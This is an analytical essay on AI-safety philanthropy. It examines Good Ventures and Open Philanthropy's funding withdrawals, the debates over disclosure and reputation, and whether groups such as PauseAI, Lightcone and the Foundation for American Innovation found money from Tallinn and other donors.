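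In response to the co-founder's post, a reader asked what people should do if they think a donor is causing harm, not just giving less effectively than possible. Gratitude is a reasonable response to a donor who saves 50 lives when the same money could have saved 100. But Habryka thought that Good Ventures' grants as a whole were bad for the world. He also said that the vast majority of readers would disagree, though, and without that premise his complaint is mostly about missed opportunities.

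A duty to leave gradually is easier to defend than a duty to keep funding. When Berger apologized for the surprise, a commenter asked how quickly Good Ventures was leaving and compared the cuts to a mass layoff, for which American rules require more notice because many people will be looking for similar work at once. Suppose six groups in a dropped area each need $300,000 a year and the remaining donors have $600,000 to give. A single group that lost its grant could probably replace it, but if all six lost theirs, the remaining donors could rescue only two. The commenter thought a funder should leave patiently if its earlier grants had helped put groups in this position. Good Ventures did this at least some of the time, since the Shrimp Welfare Project's grant ran until the end of 2025.

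### Should the funders have said what they would not pay for?

In November 2024, a forum user named Jason argued for disclosure in the comments on lukeprog's post. He did not criticize Good Ventures for declining to fund right-of-center policy work, if that was its position, because he thought people generally should not criticize donors for refusing grants that conflict with their values. But he argued that when a field depends so heavily on one funder, that funder has to be fairly open about which niches it won't fund so that everyone else can adjust. For example, someone who cares about one of those niches might do better to keep a well-paid job and donate to it than to work in it.

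Suppose, for example, that a Republican staffer is thinking of leaving her job to start an AI safety group. The group would produce 100 units of benefit if funded, and she could produce 25 by staying and donating. If she thinks the chance of funding is 50 percent, she should leave. But if Good Ventures has privately ruled out such groups and the true chance is 15 percent, she should stay. If she leaves because she doesn't know this, she will give up 25 units for an expected 15, and she may lose a career as well.

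Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures' limit should not affect people's plans much, because other donors had money for good conservative projects. In the example, that would mean the true chance is still well above 25 percent, so the staffer should leave her job whatever Good Ventures thinks. He may have been right, but she could not have checked, because she would have needed to know about the limit before she could ask who else might pay.

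The lack of a list also worked against Open Philanthropy's plans. Berger used the announcement to invite other donors to take an interest but named only one area, digital minds. One commenter asked how potential donors would learn that insects or wild animals needed money. Another, a small donor, wanted a list for the same reason. Readers made their own lists, and one included gene editing without giving a source. A gene-editing researcher who read that comment had no way to tell whether to look for new funders.

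Moskovitz said so little because, he wrote, "additional information is used as additional attack surface area." He summed up the attitude in effective altruist communities as "give an inch, fight a mile," and said people were arguing with him about the borders in private messages as well as in public. When asked why Good Ventures had not communicated more on the forum, he answered that it had done so before.

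The thread gives Moskovitz some support. He wrote dozens of comments over several days, more than almost any other donor of his size would have, and many readers reduced them to a concern about public relations. He concluded that speaking up had been a mistake, and later deleted his account. But others drew the opposite lesson. One suggested that the funders had been explaining less lately, so confusion built up and came out all at once when somebody finally answered. On that view, Moskovitz took the blame for years of missing explanations. Three months before the cuts, another participant had asked Berger for concrete examples of the couple's influence on grants and received no answer.

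A published list of exclusions would have done some harm of its own:

- Other donors might have read it as a judgment on quality, although Good Ventures said its decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.
- Reporters and politicians could have quoted it. "Democratic donor refuses conservative groups" is an easy headline, and it would have hurt grantees who were trying to work with Republicans.
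- It would have started arguments over every borderline case, which Moskovitz especially wanted to avoid.
- It would have gone out of date. Muehlhauser said the boundaries for conservative work were fuzzy and might shift.

Most of these drawbacks come from publishing the reasons and exact limits, which Jason's argument does not require. The staffer needs to know that Good Ventures is unlikely to fund her, but not why. A short list of subjects, labeled as the donors' preferences and open to change, would have told her enough. Open Philanthropy could also have answered privately when serious applicants asked. That would have avoided the headline but would not have reached people who never asked.

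One commenter made the more modest suggestion that Open Philanthropy remind readers that many of its high-level choices reflected the private opinions of Moskovitz, Tuna and its executives, and that others might reasonably disagree. Some people had treated the way it divided its budget as an expert conclusion and copied it in their own giving. The reminder would have taken almost no effort and given critics very little to attack.

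The funders became more specific, but slowly. Muehlhauser confirmed the limit on conservative advocacy only after Jason noticed what his post had left out, and another 11 months passed before Berger named several areas that Good Ventures would now consider. Restrictions are harder to announce than new openings, but the complaint about disclosure is still better founded than the complaint about money, because the funders could have addressed most of it without making any grant they disliked.

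### Did Open Philanthropy discourage rival funders?

Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund two projects and had discouraged him several times from working on them. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main channel for giving. The other was Lightspeed Grants, a Lightcone program that Habryka intended as a way for donors besides Tallinn to give to important causes.

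One commenter was surprised that Habryka counted the refusals as a failure to diversify. Tallinn already wanted to give away large sums, the commenter argued, so it seemed natural for him to pay for the system too, and the result would be a truly independent donor. If Open Philanthropy had paid, the program would have looked like one of its branches. Habryka explained that he had wanted Open Philanthropy to cover development and running costs, not to provide money to hand out, in the hope that a working system would attract other large donors. A few million dollars spent this way could in principle have brought in many times as much, but nobody can say whether it would have, because Habryka stopped much of the work on Lightspeed. He said this was in substantial part because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong.

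He granted that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave these projects to Tallinn. The implicit and explicit discouragement bothered him more. He had picked it up over the years, mostly in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people very close to them. During his last funding request, he got the strong sense that they considered the two projects a waste of time and money. By his account, they never asked how much he needed. After six months of delays, when he still expected to explain his plans, they told him they were not interested.

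This is firsthand testimony about how Open Philanthropy treated him, but much of it concerns his impressions from conversations, and he named nobody. Staff who said that Lightspeed was a poor use of his time may have been giving their honest opinion, but the effect on someone who depended on them for money would have been similar either way.

Other evidence counts against a general policy of keeping rival funders out. Open Philanthropy gave Longview early operating support, and Muehlhauser wrote that his team spent a lot of time helping to create or support other philanthropies. He hoped that several funders as large as Good Ventures would work on catastrophic risk from AI, and welcomed those that did not share his team's priorities. Berger's announcement suggests a more ordinary explanation. Open Philanthropy had concentrated on finding enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending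 targets, and planned to expand its work with other donors once it had met them. An organization with more money than good places to spend it has little reason to seek more donors. That would explain why it would not fund Lightspeed, but not why anyone would try to talk Habryka out of it.

Moskovitz's concession was limited. He wrote that he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded Habryka, which leaves open whether it did. He accepted responsibility for the time and energy the field had recently lost by relying on Good Ventures, and he agreed that having a single dominant funder was bad for everyone, including himself.

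Moskovitz wrote that his influence over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors, not from control of its board, and offered to leave the board or enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. Habryka doubted that this would be enough. He did not see how a new donor could be sure that staff were ignoring Moskovitz's preferences, though he was not very confident about this. If Open Philanthropy attracted someone with more than about $200 million, Habryka thought it would be best for some of its people to leave and set up a separate organization for that donor.

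Several participants also blamed the wider movement. One said that senior effective altruists had staked everything on two funders, Good Ventures and FTX, and discouraged attempts to find others, including by steering people away from "earning to give," which means taking a well-paid job to donate. The same commenter had given that advice and largely regretted it. Another pointed out that a nonprofit typically receives a $200,000 grant to do $200,000 worth of work, which leaves nothing for finding its next donor. Growing businesses, by contrast, often spend 20 to 60 percent of their costs on sales and marketing. The commenter suggested that 20 to 40 percent of the money Open Philanthropy directed could go toward bringing in new funders, whether it did the work itself or paid grantees extra to do it. On $500 million a year, that would be $100 million to $200 million, which seems far more than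 the task could absorb, but even 2 percent would have been $10 million.

### Did caution protect the funders' reputation?

The field loses something when funders decline risky work, so it matters whether the funders gained much by declining it. Commenters noted that hostile articles had mostly concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding. The clearest example is Politico's October 2023 report on AI fellows in Washington whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

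More than a dozen fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. The three senators, two of them Republicans, who were leading AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

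Critics made the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some, such as Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Ethics specialists objected to conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given a grant to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, whose board included Muehlhauser. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress.

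Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that it was misguided to think money motivated the organization or its funders, and that rules on the most advanced models would especially burden large companies. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director said the program did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. But Politico cited a 2022 document saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, wording that had since disappeared from Horizon's page.

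Horizon was careful, bipartisan and quiet, which is why Habryka had called it the kind of grantee that Open Philanthropy considered safe. Critics attacked it anyway, partly for being quiet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained that "it's all kind of hidden." A former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Both were objecting to hidden influence, an objection that would not apply to a protest outside OpenAI.

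But the article is a single case, and the commenters' broader observation is weaker than it looks. The areas Good Ventures dropped made up less than 5 percent of its giving. If 40 hostile articles were spread in proportion to the money, at most two would concern those areas, so finding none would prove little. If the dropped areas drew five times as much hostile coverage per dollar as the rest, about eight of the 40 would concern them, and readers would probably have noticed. The record therefore suggests that these areas were not extremely dangerous to the funders' reputation, and that leaving them could not have prevented much bad press.

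Grants can also cause trouble when the work is not unusual. One commenter cited Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an effective altruist charity bought as a conference venue with an Open Philanthropy grant. Buying a building is ordinary, but many people thought buying an expensive one contradicted the movement's values. According to the show notes for Aceso Under Glass's podcast, Berger regrets the grant.

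Nobody can observe the criticism that Open Philanthropy's caution prevented. If it had funded street protests as well as congressional fellows, Politico would have had more to report. After the 2026 attack on Altman's house, coverage soon named PauseAI's largest funder, and Open Philanthropy might have faced similar attention. Caution about protest groups may therefore have protected Good Ventures more than caution about insect welfare did.

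Habryka gave Moskovitz a different reason not to worry. He said the world tolerates billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, so it should tolerate unexplained gifts to good causes, and that giving more freely would earn Moskovitz respect overall. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the recipient of a gift can later take political positions, such as endorsing a candidate for district attorney.

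### Would an independent endowment have helped?

Moskovitz's experience with a district attorney shaped his answer to the most ambitious proposal in the thread. A commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to a legally independent grantmaker. With $100 million, for example, the grantmaker could spend $20 million a year for five years and close, or invest the money and spend about $5 million a year indefinitely if its investments held up. Good Ventures could then tell critics that it didn't control the grantmaker's decisions.

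Moskovitz's team had already persuaded him that critics would not accept this excuse, and he cited the Boudin affair as proof. If critics could link him to a prosecutor through a grant for something else, they would link him to all the controversial work that an endowment was created to fund.

The treatment of Horizon supports him, because it shows that an intermediary can make a donor look worse if people think it exists to hide the donor. Levine stressed that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy, and Horizon's director said it now operated independently. The former congressman thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide the connection, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy advisers through a supposedly separate foundation.

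Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation. He disliked adding layers between a donor and the things he wants to support, because doing so damages trust. But he favored an endowment because it would create a second source of money whose decisions Moskovitz could not influence. That benefit would not depend on whom the public blamed.

The endowment would have to be irrevocable to work. Another forum user proposed that Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures commit a fixed amount each year to EA Funds, a group of smaller grantmaking funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund. That would put more people in charge of decisions, but those people would still have to think about next year's payment. The commenter who had questioned Habryka about Lightspeed similarly argued that funding another grantmaker diversifies a field in the long term only if the funder cannot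 take the money back.

This is also why the idea was unlikely to appeal to Moskovitz. He wanted "agency over our grants," and an endowment would have meant paying for decisions he could never review or reverse, including some he would probably hate. Even if the public had blamed someone else for those decisions, he would have known that his money paid for them.

He said he might return to the idea in some years if having several large funders proved truly impossible. Habryka had recommended an endowment many times and thought it would have been a great thing to do, but believed it was now too late.

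## Did the work it declined find money elsewhere?

The groups that Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures turned away had no endowment to turn to, so they had to find other donors one at a time. Some did well in 2025, when Jaan Tallinn gave large sums to lobbying groups, a right-leaning think tank and Lightcone. The pause campaigns raised far less, and the animal welfare groups that lost funding in 2024 found mostly partial or temporary replacements.

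### What Tallinn paid for

Tallinn's fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator. These grants went to the kinds of work in dispute:

| Kind of work | Group | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depended on matching |
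|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and legislation | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | None |
| Lobbying and legislation | Encode | $516,000 | None |
| Polling and public opinion | AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | None |
| Advocacy for halting superintelligence | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Scrutiny of AI companies | AI Lab Watch | $371,000 | None |
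| Support for whistleblowers | OAISIS | $251,000 | None |
| Right-of-center policy | Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | None |
| Rationality community | Lightcone | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |

Tallinn pays a matching pledge only if other donors give too. At a one-to-one rate, for example, Lightcone would have to raise $500,000 from other donors to collect the full pledge.

These eight groups account for about $7.2 million, or a fifth of the round. Only two of them, the Foundation for American Innovation and Lightcone, are known to have lost Good Ventures' support, so the money that went to the other six may not have replaced lost funding. Tallinn's grant to the foundation was almost twice the $423,500 exit grant it got from Good Ventures in 2024, although Tallinn's was for general support and not specifically for AI policy. Lightcone may also have received $513,500 from Tallinn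 in 2024. That figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026), a compiled record whose automated check matched the amount but not the recipient.

The lobbying grants show that a donor was willing to fund this work, but not every group doing it. The Center for AI Policy closed in mid-2025 while still hoping for a grant from the same fund.

Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the 2025 list. The fund published most but not all of its recommendations, so their absence isn't conclusive. It is still surprising, because Tallinn's priorities include "speed limits" and "off-switches" for AI, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and one of his largest grants went to an institute that wants an international halt. Policy work on a halt seems to have attracted funding more easily than street campaigns for one.

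One possible reason is that the evaluators thought the campaigners were not very effective. Another is that Tallinn's fund is cautious too. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who built the software behind the fund's grant process, called it "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. If he is right, Tallinn's fund could easily object to a group for the same reason Open Philanthropy did, that it was too risky.

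### What do the pause groups live on?

PauseAI US took in $288,319 in 2024 and spent $249,095, according to tax data compiled by Longterm Wiki. That left $39,224, less than two months' spending. That November, Elmore said in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer thread, that the group had money only until the end of the year. Tallinn's fund had given it speculation grants, which are advances on a possible main grant, but nothing in the main round. The advances are weak evidence that the fund liked the group, because over 95 percent of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

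Elmore blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the shortage. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she wrote that it "will not fund us for political reasons" and that PauseAI US had no big funders. By "political reasons" she could have meant tax law, fear of bad press or the loyalty to Anthropic that she suspected, which are very different complaints.

Small donors then kept the group going. It raised $100,000 in an online appeal. Manifund's *PauseAI US* describes this as "more than a third of 2025 in runway," which implies a budget of a little under $300,000 for the year. In May 2026 the group got a larger grant. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended $200,000, about 70 percent of the group's 2024 income. That was less than half a percent of the $45.2 million that donors gave the institute in 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial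 Statements*.

PauseAI, the international organization, has less money for its size. Its leaders say it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year, while building a presence in more than 15 countries. It has no separate accounts for 2024 and 2025 because it treated February 2024 to December 2025 as a single bookkeeping period. Its national groups depend on it for funding. PauseAI UK had money from the international group only until the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

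Some donors to these groups may also be anonymous. A member of PauseAI UK listed reasons for giving anonymously, including fear of retaliation from an employer in the AI industry and also supporting think tanks that did not want to be associated with grassroots campaigning. If so, public records understate both the money and the number of people in the field who privately approve of the groups' work.

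### PauseAI's appeal

In mid-2026 PauseAI's leaders warned that their money would run out in October. They said they needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out their growth plan, and about $3.5 million to expand everywhere, with paid campaigns and senior staff in places such as Britain and the European Union.

PauseAI's leaders describe a policy expert who convinces a member of the European Parliament. She still does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and no voter has ever written to her about AI. They said this had happened at their own conference in Brussels that February, when Saskia Bricmont, a member, agreed with them but asked for more public support. In their view, better briefings would not solve this problem, so PauseAI wants to get voters to show their support.

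Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, compared politicians to the fund managers he had known in finance. A manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps his clients, but one who loses it alone goes out of business. In the same way, a politician who is alone in worrying about AI is taking a risk, and a visible movement makes it safer to speak.

PauseAI listed five conditions for an international pause and said it worked on three: a public mandate, enough political will in several major governments, and the capacity to act quickly when an event creates an opening. It left agreement among experts and officials, and the technical design of a treaty, mostly to others.

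PauseAI's evidence that its model can grow is mixed. By its own count, about 300 people marched in London in February 2026, in what it called the largest AI safety protest yet. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years, but PauseAI has never had such resources, so its record can't be used to test that. The best sign that the model can grow may be PauseAI France, which has more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff.

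One reader objected that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without a fuller account of its relationship with PauseAI US, which the appeal had described only as a separate organization. A PauseAI staff member promised to say more. Another reader asked whether PauseAI had told its volunteers that the organization supporting them might not exist in six months.

PauseAI needed $300,000 to survive, less than 1 percent of what Tallinn's fund recommended in grants in 2025. Several funders besides Open Philanthropy could have paid that. Their reluctance supports Open Philanthropy's judgment only if they made their decisions independently, and many of them share its advisers and social circle.

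### The areas Good Ventures dropped

When someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 who had lost funding, the animal welfare groups reported mostly short-term replacements. Rethink Priorities said the Navigation Fund had promised to support its insect work through 2026, but that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The Navigation Fund had also stepped in to support the Shrimp Welfare Project through 2026. Because two of the most successful replacements came from the same donor and end in the same year, the field is nearly as vulnerable to losing funding as it was before.

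Rethink Priorities had raised some money for its research on digital sentience but had no long-term commitments. Funding for that area has since recovered better than funding for the others. Longview now runs a Digital Minds Fund, and Good Ventures became open to funding the area again in October 2025.

Tallinn's fund planned a separate animal welfare round of $2 million to $4 million for 2026, and another of the same size for "human self-enhancement," which might include the gene-editing research that one forum user thought Good Ventures had dropped. Neither round is large enough to replace a dominant funder. If the Shrimp Welfare Project and a dozen similar groups each needed $500,000 a year, $4 million would cover only eight of the 13.

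### Moskovitz returns as a donor among others

In 2024 Moskovitz said he no longer wanted responsibility for the rationality community. Two years later he was preparing to give money through a platform that Habryka runs. Habryka announced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that Moskovitz would tentatively put about $5 million into the platform's first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it.

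Each donor ranks the projects or evaluators they most want to support. Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if Tallinn has $10 million, Moskovitz has $5 million and both like a $300,000 project, Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. No donor can veto a project, so if Moskovitz dislikes it, he pays nothing and Tallinn can cover the whole cost. Lobbying groups organized as (c)(4)s can apply.

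This deals with one of Moskovitz's complaints about an endowment, since he keeps control of his own money. It also means that one donor's refusal no longer rules out a grant, as it could when applicants approached Good Ventures alone. Critics could still blame Moskovitz for sharing a platform with donors who make grants he never would.

Moskovitz's part may have been important, because the other tentative commitments, not counting Tallinn's, come to a little over $9 million and might have fallen short of the $10 million that Tallinn required. Habryka aimed to announce the first recommendations around October 23, 2026, and the funders could withdraw until then, so the plan is only a sign that they were willing to give.

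### Are there more donors now?

In the 2025 review, Berger described four ways Open Philanthropy could work with other donors. It could run a pooled fund for donors with a shared interest, let a donor add money to one of its programs, recommend individual grants, or help a new philanthropist choose causes. It typically advised people who planned to give at least $1 million a year. By then it had recommended grants worth tens of millions of dollars for dozens of individual donors to fund. It has since continued to call for more money for AI safety.

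These arrangements suit some rejected applicants better than others. Berger stressed that partners' money was not interchangeable because each partner had their own preferences and limits. A pooled fund works when several donors already agree on a subject, as they did on lead poisoning. A campaign for an AI pause would need a partner who supports one, and Open Philanthropy would have to be willing to introduce the two.

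The field has more money than it did, however. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. Its figures for the other funders add up to roughly $150 million for 2025 and $780 million for 2026, so Coefficient Giving's share would fall from about 73 percent to 56 percent.

Those figures are the compiler's best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Nearly a third of the 2026 total for other funders is a $250 million contribution from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and is unlikely to fund people who picket the company. The number of donors who would consider funding a protest group matters more to it than the total, and that number seems to have grown much more slowly.

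### Election money

The largest new sums in AI politics went toward influencing elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs for state races.

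Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First to support candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

That gift complicates the suspicion that Open Philanthropy avoided political advocacy to protect Anthropic, since the company openly paid for a political fight over regulation. But it was supporting candidates who favor safeguards, and Elmore wanted a halt. A company can sincerely want safeguards and still be glad that nobody is funding advocacy for a halt.

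Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Open Philanthropy had supported. That connection doesn't show that Moskovitz, Tuna or Coefficient Giving paid for any of the election work. Coefficient Giving's best-documented political spending in 2026 is the lobbying that Legis1 found. Moskovitz and Tuna could still have paid for election work personally, as they had before.

The committees will file their final spending reports after the November 3, 2026 election, so nobody yet knows how much each side spent or whether it worked. The advocates' disputed grants were small compared with the money already committed. Leading the Future began with more than 300 times what PauseAI needed to survive for a year.

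### Did 2026 prove anyone right?

In early 2025 the caution looked wise. Berger described a year in which Congress had done little, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, and a well-organized lobby against AI safety rules had appeared. He wondered whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had contributed. He noted that the original version of SB 1047 had mobilized some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he thought the hostility of open-source AI developers had been damaging. He also admitted that he had not predicted so much opposition and that some of it may have been inevitable, given the money at stake.

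By the summer of 2026 the same caution looked much less necessary. Three years earlier, Levin had worried that a pause campaign might backfire with the experts policymakers trust. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Anthropic had already said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause the most advanced development. Many people inside the industry were now asking for something related to a pause, although slowing down is a much weaker demand than a treaty that bans training.

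The campaigners could claim some credit, since they had kept the word "pause" in the news and a radical group can make a moderate request look reasonable. PauseAI also said its Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability. But PauseAI was describing its own influence, and on a European politician rather than the staff of American AI companies.

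By PauseAI's own theory, the letter is also weak evidence for its work. Support from AI company employees is a form of expert agreement, which PauseAI said was mostly the job of other organizations. PauseAI promised to provide public support that politicians could see and count. Shortly before the letter, its leaders cited three reasons opinion was moving their way, none of which they claimed to have caused: a papal encyclical, Anthropic's dispute with the American military and the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

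People who prefer insider work have an explanation that fits at least as well. The signatories were insiders, as Scott Alexander's argument for keeping the companies' goodwill would predict. Open Philanthropy had also spent years training safety researchers. One program it supports, MATS, was training more than 100 a year by early 2025, and some graduates went to work at AI companies. If they helped organize the letter, quiet fieldbuilding achieved something that protest had not.

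It is also possible that neither strategy mattered much. People who build a technology may become frightened by what it can do, whoever has been lobbying them. No published evidence separates these explanations. Someone could compare the signatories with the alumni of funded programs, then ask the signatories what changed their minds and when. Finding many alumni among them would not show that the programs changed their minds, because the programs select people who already worry about AI. The more useful answers would come from signatories with no previous connection to AI safety, especially any who had met protesters outside their office.

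### What replacement money can and cannot show

If Good Ventures had kept funding the Foundation for American Innovation and had given it the $777,000 that Tallinn gave in 2025, the foundation would have done the same work, and Tallinn could have given that money to his next choice. When Good Ventures left, the field therefore lost whatever that next project would have achieved. The foundation's success doesn't show how large that loss was. If his next choice was nearly as good, the field lost almost as much as it would have if the foundation had closed.

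This reasoning assumes Tallinn had a fixed budget, which may be wrong. His fund had expected to give $10 million to $20 million in 2025 and gave over $34 million. If strong applications persuaded him to spend more, some of the replacement money was new, and the field lost less from Open Philanthropy's refusal. To tell whether that happened, outsiders would need to know what he would otherwise have done with the money.

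Failure to find money elsewhere is just as hard to interpret, because it would fit either side's explanation. If PauseAI runs out of money this month, Open Philanthropy's defenders could say that the whole field had judged PauseAI a poor investment. Open Philanthropy's critics could answer that other donors copied the largest one, or that ordinary people who want a pause do not make large donations.

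Slowing AI became a respectable idea while Good Ventures was paying for almost no pause advocacy, but that doesn't show whether its money would have helped. The advocacy may never have needed it. With more support, the idea might have gained acceptance in 2024, before the companies had built much more powerful systems. Or a large grant from a billionaire with a stake in Anthropic might have made the campaigners easier to dismiss and delayed the idea's acceptance.

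Funders could reduce the uncertainty by comparing applicants that just reached their bar with similar ones that just missed it. If the two groups did equally well over the next few years, the grants probably made little difference. If the funded group did much better, the refusals held the others back. Tallinn's fund is well placed to try this because its evaluators already record numerical estimates for each applicant. But this would measure the effect of a modest grant on a small organization. It couldn't show what a pause campaign with $10 million a year would have done since 2023, because PauseAI has never had a tenth of that.
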